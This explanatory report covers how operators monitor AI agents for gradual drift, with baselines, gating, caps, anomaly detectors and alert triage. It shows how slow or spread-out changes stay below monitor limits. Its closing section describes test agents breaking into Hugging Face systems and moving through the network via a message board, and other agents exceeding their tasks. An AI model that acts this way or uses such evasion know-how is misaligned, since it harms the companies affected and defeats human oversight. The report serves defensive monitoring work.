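The gap stops growing when the update removes as much as the rise adds. This happens when w · g = b, so the gap settles at

g = b/w

If b/w is below the limit, the alarm never comes, however long the rise continues.

With w = 0.1 and a rise of 14 calls a day, the gap settles at 140. A limit of 150 calls therefore raises no alarm. A frozen reference of 1,000 calls with the same limit gives a very different result:

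| Day | Calls | Gap to the rolling baseline | Gap to the frozen reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,014 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 1,070 | 57 | 70 |
| 11 | 1,154 | 96 | 154, alarm |
| 30 | 1,420 | 134 | 420, alarm |
| 60 | 1,840 | 140 | 840, alarm |

After 60 days the agent makes 840 more calls a day than at the start, and the rolling baseline has raised no alarm. The frozen reference raises an alarm on day 11, but it would also do so if the extra calls came from new customers, because the counts would be identical.

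Random variation makes the rolling baseline somewhat more sensitive than this. According to *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012), the standard deviation of such an average is √(w/(2 − w)) times that of a single value, or 23% here. If the daily counts have a standard deviation of 20, the gap between a day's count and the baseline has a standard deviation of about 20.5. A gap that averages 140 would exceed the limit of 150 on almost a third of days. But if the daily count rises by 9 each day, the gap averages 90 and exceeds the limit on only about one day in 600, even though the count has risen by 540 after 60 days.

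### Choosing the weight

A smaller weight makes slow change easier to detect, but the baseline then takes longer to adjust to legitimate change. Suppose a new tool permanently adds 400 calls a day. The table compares three weights, ignoring random variation:

| Weight w | Fastest steady rise without an alarm | Days of alarms after the new tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45 calls a day | 3 |
| 0.1 | 15 calls a day | 10 |
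| 0.02 | 3 calls a day | 49 |

No weight does well in both columns, because the baseline treats the two kinds of change in the same way.

A plain average over a fixed window has the same problem, because the average of the last N days lags (N + 1)/2 days behind a steady rise. With the weekly window that AWS recommends for agents under development, the lag is four days, so a limit of 150 fails to catch rises of up to 37 calls a day. With a 30-day window, it fails to catch rises of up to 9 calls a day.

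More elaborate baselines can absorb even faster change. Holt-Winters smoothing estimates the trend, so its forecast eventually includes a steady rise, however steep, and the gap shrinks to zero. Alarms can come only in the early days. Even without the trend term, Brutlag's band widens because it is a multiple of the average past error. If the gap settles at 140, the average error approaches 140 too, and a multiplier of 3 raises the limit to 420. The conformal rule also adjusts to lasting change, since it holds the long-run alarm rate at its target.

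Microsoft acknowledges in its documentation that slow changes in behaviour "probably won't trigger an alert" under dynamic thresholds, the self-adjusting limits in Azure Monitor. These thresholds are meant to detect significant deviations, and Azure Monitor calculates them from the last ten days of data.

### Hong's drifting robots

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, measured how fast a change has to be before a monitor detects it. The experiments used four kinds of simulated walking robot, each with a neural network that predicted its next sensor readings. Each run lasted 1,000 steps. The readings were accurate for the first 300 steps, and then the velocity readings began to drift, with an error of ε · t after t steps of drift. Three kinds of detector monitored the network's prediction error. Hong tried 16 values of the drift rate ε, with 80 runs for each combination of settings.

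As the drift rate increased, the share of runs with an alarm jumped from near 0 to near 100% within a narrow range of rates. Hong says that the slower drifts were "absorbed as normal variation". This differs from the absorption in the tool-call example because Hong's baseline did not update. The z-score detector, which counts standard deviations from normal, compared recent errors with a baseline frozen before the drift. It missed the slow drifts because their effect on the prediction error stayed within the error's ordinary variation, the noise floor, until the run ended.

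The length of the runs therefore helped determine the threshold. A drift of 0.001 per step reaches 0.7 after 700 steps. In a run twice as long, the drift would have grown well beyond 0.7, and the same detector might have raised an alarm. With a rolling baseline, a longer run might have made no difference.

But a detector with a frozen baseline can still react too slowly. When the one-legged robot's readings drifted by 0.05 per step, it fell after 25 steps on average, and no detector raised an alarm, though this robot often fell even with almost no drift. Similarly, an operator who waits for a slow change to become visible may notice it only after the agent has done serious damage.

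Hong's strongest claim is that periodic drift, which swings above and below zero, is completely invisible to monitors of this kind. The periodic drift in the experiments was ε · sin(2π · 0.01 · t), which repeats every 100 steps, and none of the detectors found it at any intensity. However, comparing it with linear drift at the same ε is misleading, because the linear drift reaches 700ε by the end of the run and the periodic drift never exceeds ε. At ε = 0.01, Hong reports that linear drift, which grew to 7, raised the power of the prediction error to about 200 times its normal level, while periodic drift, which never exceeded 0.01, left it at 0.8 times.

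It is fairer to compare the sizes the drifts reached. Multiplying Hong's detection thresholds by 700 gives the size of the linear drift at the end of the run. The ranges come from different settings of the z-score detector:

| Robot | Final linear drift at the detection threshold | Largest periodic drift tested |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.2 to 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Hopper (one-legged) | 4.9 to 8.4 | 0.5 |
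| Walker2d | 0.2 to 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Ant | 0.07 to 0.7 | 0.5 |

For Hopper, the largest periodic drift was only about a tenth of the smallest linear drift at the threshold, so the missing alarms are weak evidence. For the other robots, the most sensitive settings detected linear drifts that ended below 0.5 but missed periodic drifts that reached 0.5. Periodic drift may therefore still be harder to detect than linear drift, although sensitive settings also raise more false alarms. On Walker2d, detectors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of runs with almost no drift.

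Hong's explanation, that the positive and negative halves of the cycle cancel out, is also doubtful because the prediction error is squared, so deviations in either direction increase it. A better test would compare linear and periodic drifts with the same peak size. Until someone runs that test, the claim that periodic drift is fundamentally invisible goes beyond the evidence.

### The Agent Stability Index

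Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes a measure of gradual change for groups of language-model agents that work together. The Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures, each scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The index averages the three measures in each group, then weights the groups:

| Group | Weight | What the three measures track |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | similarity of answers to equivalent requests, reasoning steps, accuracy of stated confidence |
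| Tool use | 0.25 | choice of tools, their order, the values passed to them |
| Coordination | 0.25 | agreement between agents, messages per handover, adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | length of answers, new kinds of error, how often people intervene |

The first 20 interactions of each workflow form the baseline. The software calculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when it falls below 0.75 for three windows in a row. Because the baseline is frozen, it does not absorb gradual change as a rolling average does. But 20 interactions may be a poor sample of the agents' work.

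The weights can also hide a complete change in one area. If all three tool-use measures fall to zero and the other nine stay at 1, the index is 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75. An alarm requires an index below 0.75, so there is none, even though the agents' tool use has nothing in common with the baseline. A separate limit for each group, like Dubey's separate sums, would detect this.

Rath simulated 847 workflows and reports that detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions and that drifting systems had a success rate of 50.6%, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. Rath measured no deployed agents, so these figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and can't show how often real agents drift. The paper is easy to misread because its limitations section refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and to observation windows of up to 18 months, but those months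 were also simulated.

### Gradual change in deployed agents

Anthropic's published measurements of real Claude Code use show a gradual change in turn length, the time the agent works before it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so a chart of the median would not have shown the change.

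A rise of 20 minutes in three months is about 13 seconds a day. With w = 0.1, a rolling baseline would lag the measure by only about two minutes. A frozen reference with a limit of five minutes would have raised an alarm after about three weeks. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, the increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. An operator would therefore probably not have found a release date that matched the rise.

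The work people give agents also changes. In a separate study over seven months, Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half, while people increasingly used the agent to run code, analyse data and write documents. This is data drift, and nothing suggests that an operator should have stopped it. Both studies cover many users, and the mix of users was changing, so they don't show that any single agent drifted.

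The evidence of harmful change is weaker. *AMD Director Documents Claude Code's Decline* describes a complaint that Stella Laurenzo, AMD's director of AI, filed in April 2026, based on nearly 7,000 coding sessions. From early March, Claude Code reportedly read about a third as much existing code before making edits, rewrote whole files twice as often and began to abandon tasks. This is a second-hand report of one customer's count, and it doesn't establish the cause or whether the change was gradual. If the change was sudden, the methods in the previous section would apply.

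No published study appears to have followed a single deployed agent for months and recorded a slow deviation that a rolling baseline missed. The risk of missing one follows from how a rolling baseline is calculated, and the Claude Code figures show that agents' telemetry can change slowly enough for that risk to matter. How often such a change is harmful remains unknown.

### A rolling baseline beside a frozen reference

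The operator can compare each day's count with both a rolling baseline and a frozen reference. The rolling baseline detects sudden changes from the agent's recent level of activity, and the frozen reference detects the total change since the last approval. If only the frozen reference raises an alarm, the change was probably slow. If only the rolling baseline does, the agent may have returned abruptly to an earlier level.

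A moving average can also be compared with a frozen baseline. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* describes a method that compares a moving average of recent errors with a fixed error rate from a period without drift. The rolling baseline uses the same kind of average to define what is normal, but here it summarises current behaviour. This helps detect slow change. Suppose the agent's calls rise by 2 a day and the daily standard deviation is again 20. Ignoring random variation, a single day's count exceeds a limit of three standard deviations above the frozen baseline on day 31. The moving average varies much less, so its limit is only about 14 calls above the baseline, which it exceeds on day 14.

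A CUSUM against the frozen reference would work similarly, but both methods need a series with a stable normal level. In Hong's experiments, CUSUM had a false-alarm rate above 95% even without drift, because the normal prediction errors changed over time. For an agent with weekly cycles, the frozen reference should therefore be a full weekly profile.

The main drawback of a frozen reference is that someone has to review legitimate growth. If an agent's calls grow by 14 a day and the reference is reset after each alarm, a reviewer has to make a decision every 11 days, or about 33 times a year. With a hundred such agents and four growing series each, that is about 36 decisions a day. Widening the frozen limit to 500 calls reduces this to about 11 a day, but a harmful change can then grow to 500 calls before anyone looks.

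Measuring calls per task instead of calls per day removes much of this work, since new customers add tasks without necessarily changing how the agent handles each one. This measure doesn't help if the extra calls come from unwanted tasks that look like ordinary ones, so the operator still needs a limit on total calls.

Before operators set a new frozen reference after a model update, they should compare the agent's latest behaviour under the old model with the old reference. Otherwise the new reference will include any unnoticed drift.

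### Keeping suspicious data out of the baseline

Another remedy is a gated update, in which the software stops updating the baseline when new data look suspicious. *Edge Triggering in IoT Mesh Networks* (2026), a study of event detection with networked sensors, uses a simple version that updates the baseline only while the current reading is below 80% of the alarm threshold. This keeps the beginning and end of an event, as well as its peak, out of the baseline.

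In the tool-call example, 80% of the limit is 120 calls. With a rise of 14 calls a day, the gap passes 120 on day 19 and the baseline stops updating. The gap then grows by 14 a day and exceeds 150 on day 22. But a rise of up to 12 calls a day never takes the gap past 120, so the baseline keeps updating and absorbs the change. The gate therefore reduces the fastest rise that can go unnoticed by only 3 calls a day, from 15 to 12.

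The drawback is lock-in, which SPOT also has. If a new tool permanently adds 400 calls a day, the baseline never updates and the alarms continue until somebody resets it. A smaller permanent increase can cause lock-in without raising an alarm. An extra 130 calls a day stops the updates, so the baseline stays out of date and a further increase of just over 20 calls triggers an alarm.

*Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026), a paper on forecasting from changing data, uses lock-in deliberately. It compares a fast average of recent squared errors with a slow one. If drift lasts long enough, both averages settle at the new level and the difference disappears. In a "sticky floor" variant, the slow average updates only while the fast one stays close to it. A large enough drift therefore freezes the slow average at the old level, and the difference remains visible.

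The baseline can also ignore the most recent data for a fixed time. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) does this for ship motors, so that the baseline doesn't learn a real fault before the monitor detects it. With a delay of l days, the gap in the tool-call example settles at b · (1/w + l). A one-week delay raises the gap from 140 to 238 and triggers an alarm on day 12. Alarms after a legitimate step change then last a week longer.

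In August 2022, Microsoft added a form of gating to Azure Monitor, which now detects prolonged outages and excludes them from its calculations. Microsoft's *Generally available* (2022) explains that, before then, a long service problem could distort the thresholds long afterwards. Microsoft's *Create a metric alert with dynamic thresholds* also describes a manual option, "Ignore data before", which discards older history. This option is useful after a known change, but it doesn't detect gradual change.

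### A test on industrial attacks

*Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed, rolling and gated references on recordings from industrial test systems. The team applied each of five existing detectors to each of three datasets. One dataset, SWaT, comes from a water-treatment plant built for research and includes a ten-hour attack.

The rolling reference was recalculated every hour from a 12-hour window that ended an hour earlier. The gated version skipped an update if more than 20% of the previous hour's readings exceeded a high threshold. It could skip at most 24 updates in a row, so the reference could not stay frozen permanently, but readings from a long enough attack would eventually enter it.

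On SWaT, the fixed reference became badly out of date. With a limit meant to flag 1% of normal readings, four of the five detectors flagged about 80%. Updating the reference had mixed effects on how well the scores separated attacks from normal operation, measured by ROC AUC:

| Detector | Fixed | Rolling | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.814 | 0.771 | 0.802 |
| FuSAGNet | 0.848 | 0.709 | 0.920 |
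| TranAD | 0.428 | 0.391 | 0.391 |
| NSIBF | 0.836 | 0.823 | 0.834 |
| GeCo | 0.887 | 0.518 | 0.518 |

Rolling updates lowered all five scores, partly because the reference absorbed the long attack. With gating, FuSAGNet scored higher than it had with a fixed reference. When it also used a rolling alarm threshold, it flagged 71.2% of attack readings and 1.4% of normal ones. For GeCo, whose fixed reference had worked well, the same change cut detection from 68.8% of attack readings to 5.2%. GeCo's gated score equals its rolling score, so the gate probably had little or no effect. A gate that relies on alarms can't protect the baseline from an attack that triggers too few of them.

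The best policy was to update only when the fixed reference was clearly out of date, which Shi and colleagues defined as typical residuals more than ten times their expected size. Averaged over all 15 combinations, the AUC was 0.751 without updates, 0.759 with gated updates everywhere and 0.809 with gated updates only where this test recommended them. Updating worsened results in all eight combinations where the reference still fit by this test.

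The test used each complete recording, including data that a live monitor would not yet have. It also transferred poorly to short recordings from a chemical plant, where updating improved results in only 5 of the 17 cases where the test recommended it. All of these recordings came from machinery, not AI agents.

An attacker may also try to shift the baseline deliberately. Kloft and Laskov (2010) proved in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* that the expected shift of a self-updating average stays bounded if the attacker controls only a limited share of its data and the operator suspends updates when the false-alarm rate gets too high.

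### A cap on total movement

A movement cap limits how far the rolling baseline can move before a person approves a new starting point. Suppose the approved level is 1,000 calls a day and the cap is 300. The baseline can then follow ordinary changes up to 1,300. If the alarm limit is 150 above the baseline, anything over 1,450 calls a day triggers an alarm, whether the rise takes a month or a year.

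The table applies the remedies to the same agent, with w = 0.1 and no random variation:

| Method | Alarm during a rise of 14 calls a day | Fastest steady rise that never raises an alarm | Alarms after a legitimate step of 400 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling baseline alone | never | 15 calls a day | 10 days |
| Rolling baseline with a one-week delay | day 12 | 8.8 calls a day | 17 days |
| Gated updates (below 80% of the limit) | day 22 | 12 calls a day | until somebody resets the baseline |
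| Frozen reference | day 11 | none | until somebody resets the reference |
| Rolling baseline with a cap of 300 | day 33 | none | 10 days |

Only the frozen reference and the cap eventually detect every steady rise. The cap takes three times as long in this example, but it adjusts to the legitimate step without help. It also needs fewer decisions, about 17 a year for an agent that grows by 14 calls a day, compared with 33 for the frozen reference. Instead of waiting for the alarm, the software can request approval when the baseline reaches the cap, which happens on day 31 here.

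The operator has to base the cap on how much harm an unnoticed change could do. An extra 450 searches of a public website a day may be harmless, but an extra 450 downloads of customer files would be far too many. The baseline also needs a cap on downward change, because an agent might gradually stop making required security checks.

A cap on one measure doesn't limit the others. An agent can keep its total at 1,000 calls a day while slowly replacing searches with file downloads, so the operator needs caps on the tool mix as well. Each additional cap means more approvals. Every approval lets the baseline rise by up to another 300 calls, so the slow change can continue if the reviewer approves the new level without finding out why the calls increased.

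## What happens when flagged agent activity is reviewed

Whoever receives an alarm has to check whether the agent's behaviour was legitimate. In October 2026 the cloud data company Snowflake published the results of its reviewers' checks on 610 agent sessions that its detection software had flagged in internal company data.

| Reviewers' conclusion | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
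| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if all 28 open cases were confirmed, only 8% of the flagged sessions would have warranted an alarm. Most of the others were defensive security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks and other ordinary technical work that resembled an attack. The confirmed cases included people misusing agents and agents doing more than they were asked to do.

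Snowflake warns against reading these figures as the detector's accuracy in production. The detector itself selected the sessions, the reviewers used conservative criteria, and 26 cases remained unresolved. The review also gives no information about misuse in sessions the detector did not flag.

### How Snowflake's detector works

The detector evaluates the content of a session's recorded actions. It doesn't compare hourly counts with an expected value, so it is not a time-series baseline.

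First, the software turns the trace into an ordered sequence of messages, tool calls and results. It removes sensitive data and replaces identities with aliases, so that the model can track who did what without receiving names. It splits sessions that are too long to process at once into overlapping pieces. A triage step selects suspicious items, a separate stage evaluates them, and the software combines the findings into one result per session. If a model returns an unusable answer, the software records a failure, so that a session the detector could not evaluate does not count as harmless.

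In another account of the detector, Snowflake describes two internal trials. The first covered about 6,000 sessions by staff whose job is to test the company's systems by attacking them. The detector initially found risky activity by every tester, but it issued no alerts once it took their authorisation into account. This shows that context can remove false alarms, but Snowflake does not report whether any tester exceeded their authorisation, so the trial doesn't show whether a real violation would still have raised an alert.

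The second trial covered about 12,000 records from ordinary engineering staff, and the detector flagged three people. In one case, an agent had wrongly terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two people were doing development work that looked like network enumeration (listing the machines and services on a network). Snowflake now runs the detector on about 18,000 records a day and reports that it flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or fewer than about 36 a day.

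A baseline has less information than this detector, because a permission check and the first step of an intrusion may add the same number of calls to an hourly total. However, the 3.4% can't be applied to a baseline, because the share of alarms that are real also depends on how many checks the software makes and how rare deviations are.

### A thousand agents and 240,000 checks

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and checks ten measures for each of them every hour. That makes 1,000 × 10 × 24 = 240,000 checks a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, normal behaviour triggers 240 alarms. If five real deviations occur on the same day and the monitor catches all of them, the share of real alarms is

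5 ÷ (240 + 5) ≈ 2%

At ten minutes per alarm, the reviews take about 41 hours a day, which is full-time work for five people. Because 98% of the alarms are false, a reviewer who dismissed them all unread would rarely be wrong.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to five in 240,000, or one in 48,000. To reach that rate, an operator who sets each limit at the highest value so far would need 48,000 hourly values per series, or about five and a half years of normal data. Extreme value theory can estimate such a limit from less data, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail.

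The operator can instead require more evidence before an alarm reaches a person. One option is to require the same measure to exceed its limit for two or more hours in a row (persistence). Another is to require two measures of the same agent to exceed their limits in the same hour (agreement). If false alarms were independent, both would work very well. The chance of two in a row would be 0.001², which would leave about one false alarm every four days.

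False alarms are rarely independent, because one large legitimate job can run for several hours and raise tool calls and tokens together. The two "clustered" columns of the table assume that a value above the limit has a 30% chance of being followed by another, and that a fifth of the 240 values above the limit come in pairs from the same agent. The share of alarms that are real also assumes that the monitor still catches all five deviations.

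| Rule | False alarms a day if independent | False alarms a day if clustered | Share of real alarms if clustered | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One measure, one hour | 240 | 240 | 2% | none |
| Same measure, two hours in a row | 0.24 | 72 | 6% | 1 hour |
| Same measure, three hours in a row | 0.0002 | 22 | 19% | 2 hours |
| Two measures in the same hour | 1.1 | 24 | 17% | none if both react at once |

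The two-hour persistence rule also misses short deviations. If two of the five deviations affect only one hourly value, the rule catches three, and 4% of alarms are real instead of 6%.

Requiring several measures to agree misses deviations that affect only one of them. An agent that replaces searches with file downloads changes its tool mix, but its error rate and its number of calls and tokens may stay the same. Some measures also react later than others. The task completion rate changes only when tasks end, so waiting for it to change can take hours.

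An operator can combine the rules so that an extreme value or a call to a forbidden tool triggers an alarm at once, while a moderate excess triggers one only if it persists or appears in a second measure. This keeps the delay short in the cases where an hour matters most, but it causes some additional false alarms.

### Google's three layers

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection automates part of the review. In September 2026 it was in private preview, available only to selected customers. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. Statistical methods and small machine-learning models first pick out unusual sessions. A language model then reads those sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation. A third layer can examine single tool calls, including their parameters and the state of each execution.

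Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* follows an example through the system. A user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its list_inventory tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The calls produce no errors and may not break any explicit policy.

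The first layer flags the session because of the number of calls and their repetition. The language model in the second layer classifies the exchange as systematic scraping, the bulk copying of data, based on the large batches and jumping start positions. If needed, the third layer can examine the individual calls and their parameters.

The system reports "Resource exhaustion" with critical severity and 95% probability. It recommends limiting or blocking the tool for this user, checking authorisation before bulk access and adding an alert for this pattern of calls.

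Neither the call count nor the pattern shows that the user was doing anything wrong, since an employee preparing the annual stocktake might make the same request. The 95% probability doesn't establish wrongdoing either, because Help Net Security reports no test of how often findings with that probability are correct. In Snowflake's review, "mechanism and model confidence were poor substitutes for context."

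Even so, a second layer can save a lot of work. Suppose each of the 245 alarms in the example leads to one session, and a language model dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones. On average, people then receive 12 false alarms and 4.5 real ones, so about 27% of the alarms they see are real instead of 2%. The model's 95% and 90% rates are invented, and an operator would have to measure the actual ones.

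### What the first layer doesn't flag

The language model reads only the sessions that the first layer selects. If the first layer selects 70% of deviations and the second judges 90% of those correctly, the system detects

0.7 × 0.9 = 63%

A perfect language model would raise this to 70% and no further.

The inventory example shows how a deviation could stay below the first layer's limit. Retrieving a catalogue of 20,000 items at 100 items per call takes 200 calls, which is an obvious outlier in one session if five calls are normal. But a user who made five calls a day would have the complete catalogue after 40 days. A detector that scores each session separately would flag none of them, so none would reach the language model. A daily count per user would also miss the pattern, but a total over several weeks might catch it.

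The same limitation applies to the failures that step-by-step monitors miss, such as an agent working from the wrong document. A language model might notice the mistake if it read the session, but the statistics don't flag the session for review.

An operator can send a random sample of unflagged sessions to the second layer. If five of 20,000 unflagged sessions a day contain a deviation, a daily sample of 200 will include one about every 20 days. This is too slow to catch intruders, but over several months it gives a rough estimate of how much the first layer misses. Snowflake checked more thoroughly in its trials by having three reasoning models independently review every record, including those the detector had classified as harmless. People then examined the cases on which the models disagreed.

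Google's analysis also runs separately from the agent's work, so it doesn't slow the agent down or stop the action it is analysing. An application can retrieve the findings and use them to block later tool calls. In the inventory example, this might save the second half of the catalogue, but it can't undo deletions that have already happened.

### Task, permissions and planned changes

If an agent that normally reads 20 customer files an hour reads 300, a seasonal baseline can show that this is unusual for a Tuesday afternoon. To decide whether to stop the agent, a reviewer also needs to know what task it had, whose permissions it used and whether anyone had planned a change.

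The reviewer has to see the original request to judge whether flagged activity was justified. Accessing 300 files may be exactly what the task requires if a manager asked the agent to check all contracts that expire this year, but if a customer asked about one late delivery, even a second file needs an explanation. Google's system requires telemetry that includes prompts and responses for its analysis. An operator who stores only counts and tool names cannot make this judgement afterwards.

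The files may also be relevant to the task but off limits to the person who asked. An agent often has broader access than its users, so it can fetch files they could not open themselves. Snowflake gives the example of an agent that includes restricted financial data in its answer to a support request from an unauthorised user. This may take only one extra call, which would not stand out against any baseline. The operator can enforce some of these limits directly. Snowflake (2026) offers data access policies that apply specifically when an agent is taking part in a session.

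A planned change can explain an alarm if its expected effects match what happened. If the change record describes a new search tool that adds about one call per task, that explains a rise from 3.2 to 4.2 calls per task, but not 280 additional file reads on the same afternoon. If reviewers close every alarm that coincides with a deployment, an intruder can avoid investigation by acting during one.

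Detectors can use some of this context before an alarm reaches a person. After its review, Snowflake decided to make ownership, authorisation, requested scope and actual effect central evidence before escalating a case. Google is developing a feature to let customers describe anomalies in their own business in ordinary language, combine these descriptions with fixed rules and test them on past traffic. Such rules need accurate records. If an employee's authorisation to attack test systems remains in the database after a project ends, the detector may fail to flag an unauthorised attack.

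### Different responses to different anomalies

AWS recommends sending anomalies to three queues. Performance anomalies, such as high latency, go to automated investigation. Behavioural anomalies, such as a changed choice of tools, go to a person for review. Security-relevant anomalies go immediately to whoever is responsible for security. AWS warns that treating every anomaly as equally urgent leads teams to ignore real problems.

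In the company with 240 false alarms a day, suppose four of the ten measures concern performance, five concern behaviour and one concerns access to restricted data. If all measures have the same false-alarm rate, 96 false alarms about performance go to automated investigation, 120 about behaviour go to reviewers and 24 about data access go to the security team. The security team can respond to its 24 quickly because it doesn't have to find them among the others. The total number of false alarms stays the same, but a false alarm that starts a script is less disruptive than one that wakes somebody at night.

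A case can go to the wrong queue if the operator chooses the queue only by which measure was flagged. Google's system labels the inventory scraping "Resource exhaustion", which sounds like a performance problem, although somebody may be stealing the catalogue. An automated investigation based only on speed and cost might add computing capacity. The operator should therefore also consider which data and permissions are involved, and an automated investigation should be able to pass a case to the security team.

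### The alarms in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have published accounts of how they noticed the activity.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the first detection to a pipeline in which a language model sorts security telemetry. Correlating several signals revealed the intrusion. The attackers' log contained more than 17,000 events, but Hugging Face does not name unusual volume as one of the signals. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

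OpenAI's response began with an alert on 19 July about unusual identity-related API calls, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The report doesn't specify whether the calls were unusual in number or in kind. Neither account therefore shows that a volume baseline raised the alarm, though a volume signal may have contributed.

Hugging Face also found that legitimate work can resemble an attack. When its staff submitted the attackers' commands to commercial language models for analysis, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff used an open-weight model on their own servers instead.

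OpenAI later tested a second model that reviews an agent's tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments on recorded runs from the incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. An operator would also need to know how often it flags harmless actions to judge its usefulness in daily operation.

In the Hugging Face incident, staff reviewed a real deviation and cleared it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. Axios does not give their reasons, but the agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, so suspicious activity may have looked like part of the assignment. Another internal team had seen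 an agent use the message board a month earlier.

Snowflake requires its reviewers to give a reason for every decision, and it keeps earlier decisions when somebody adds a new one. If a similar alarm comes in later, the next reviewer can check whether the reason for clearing the first alarm still holds.
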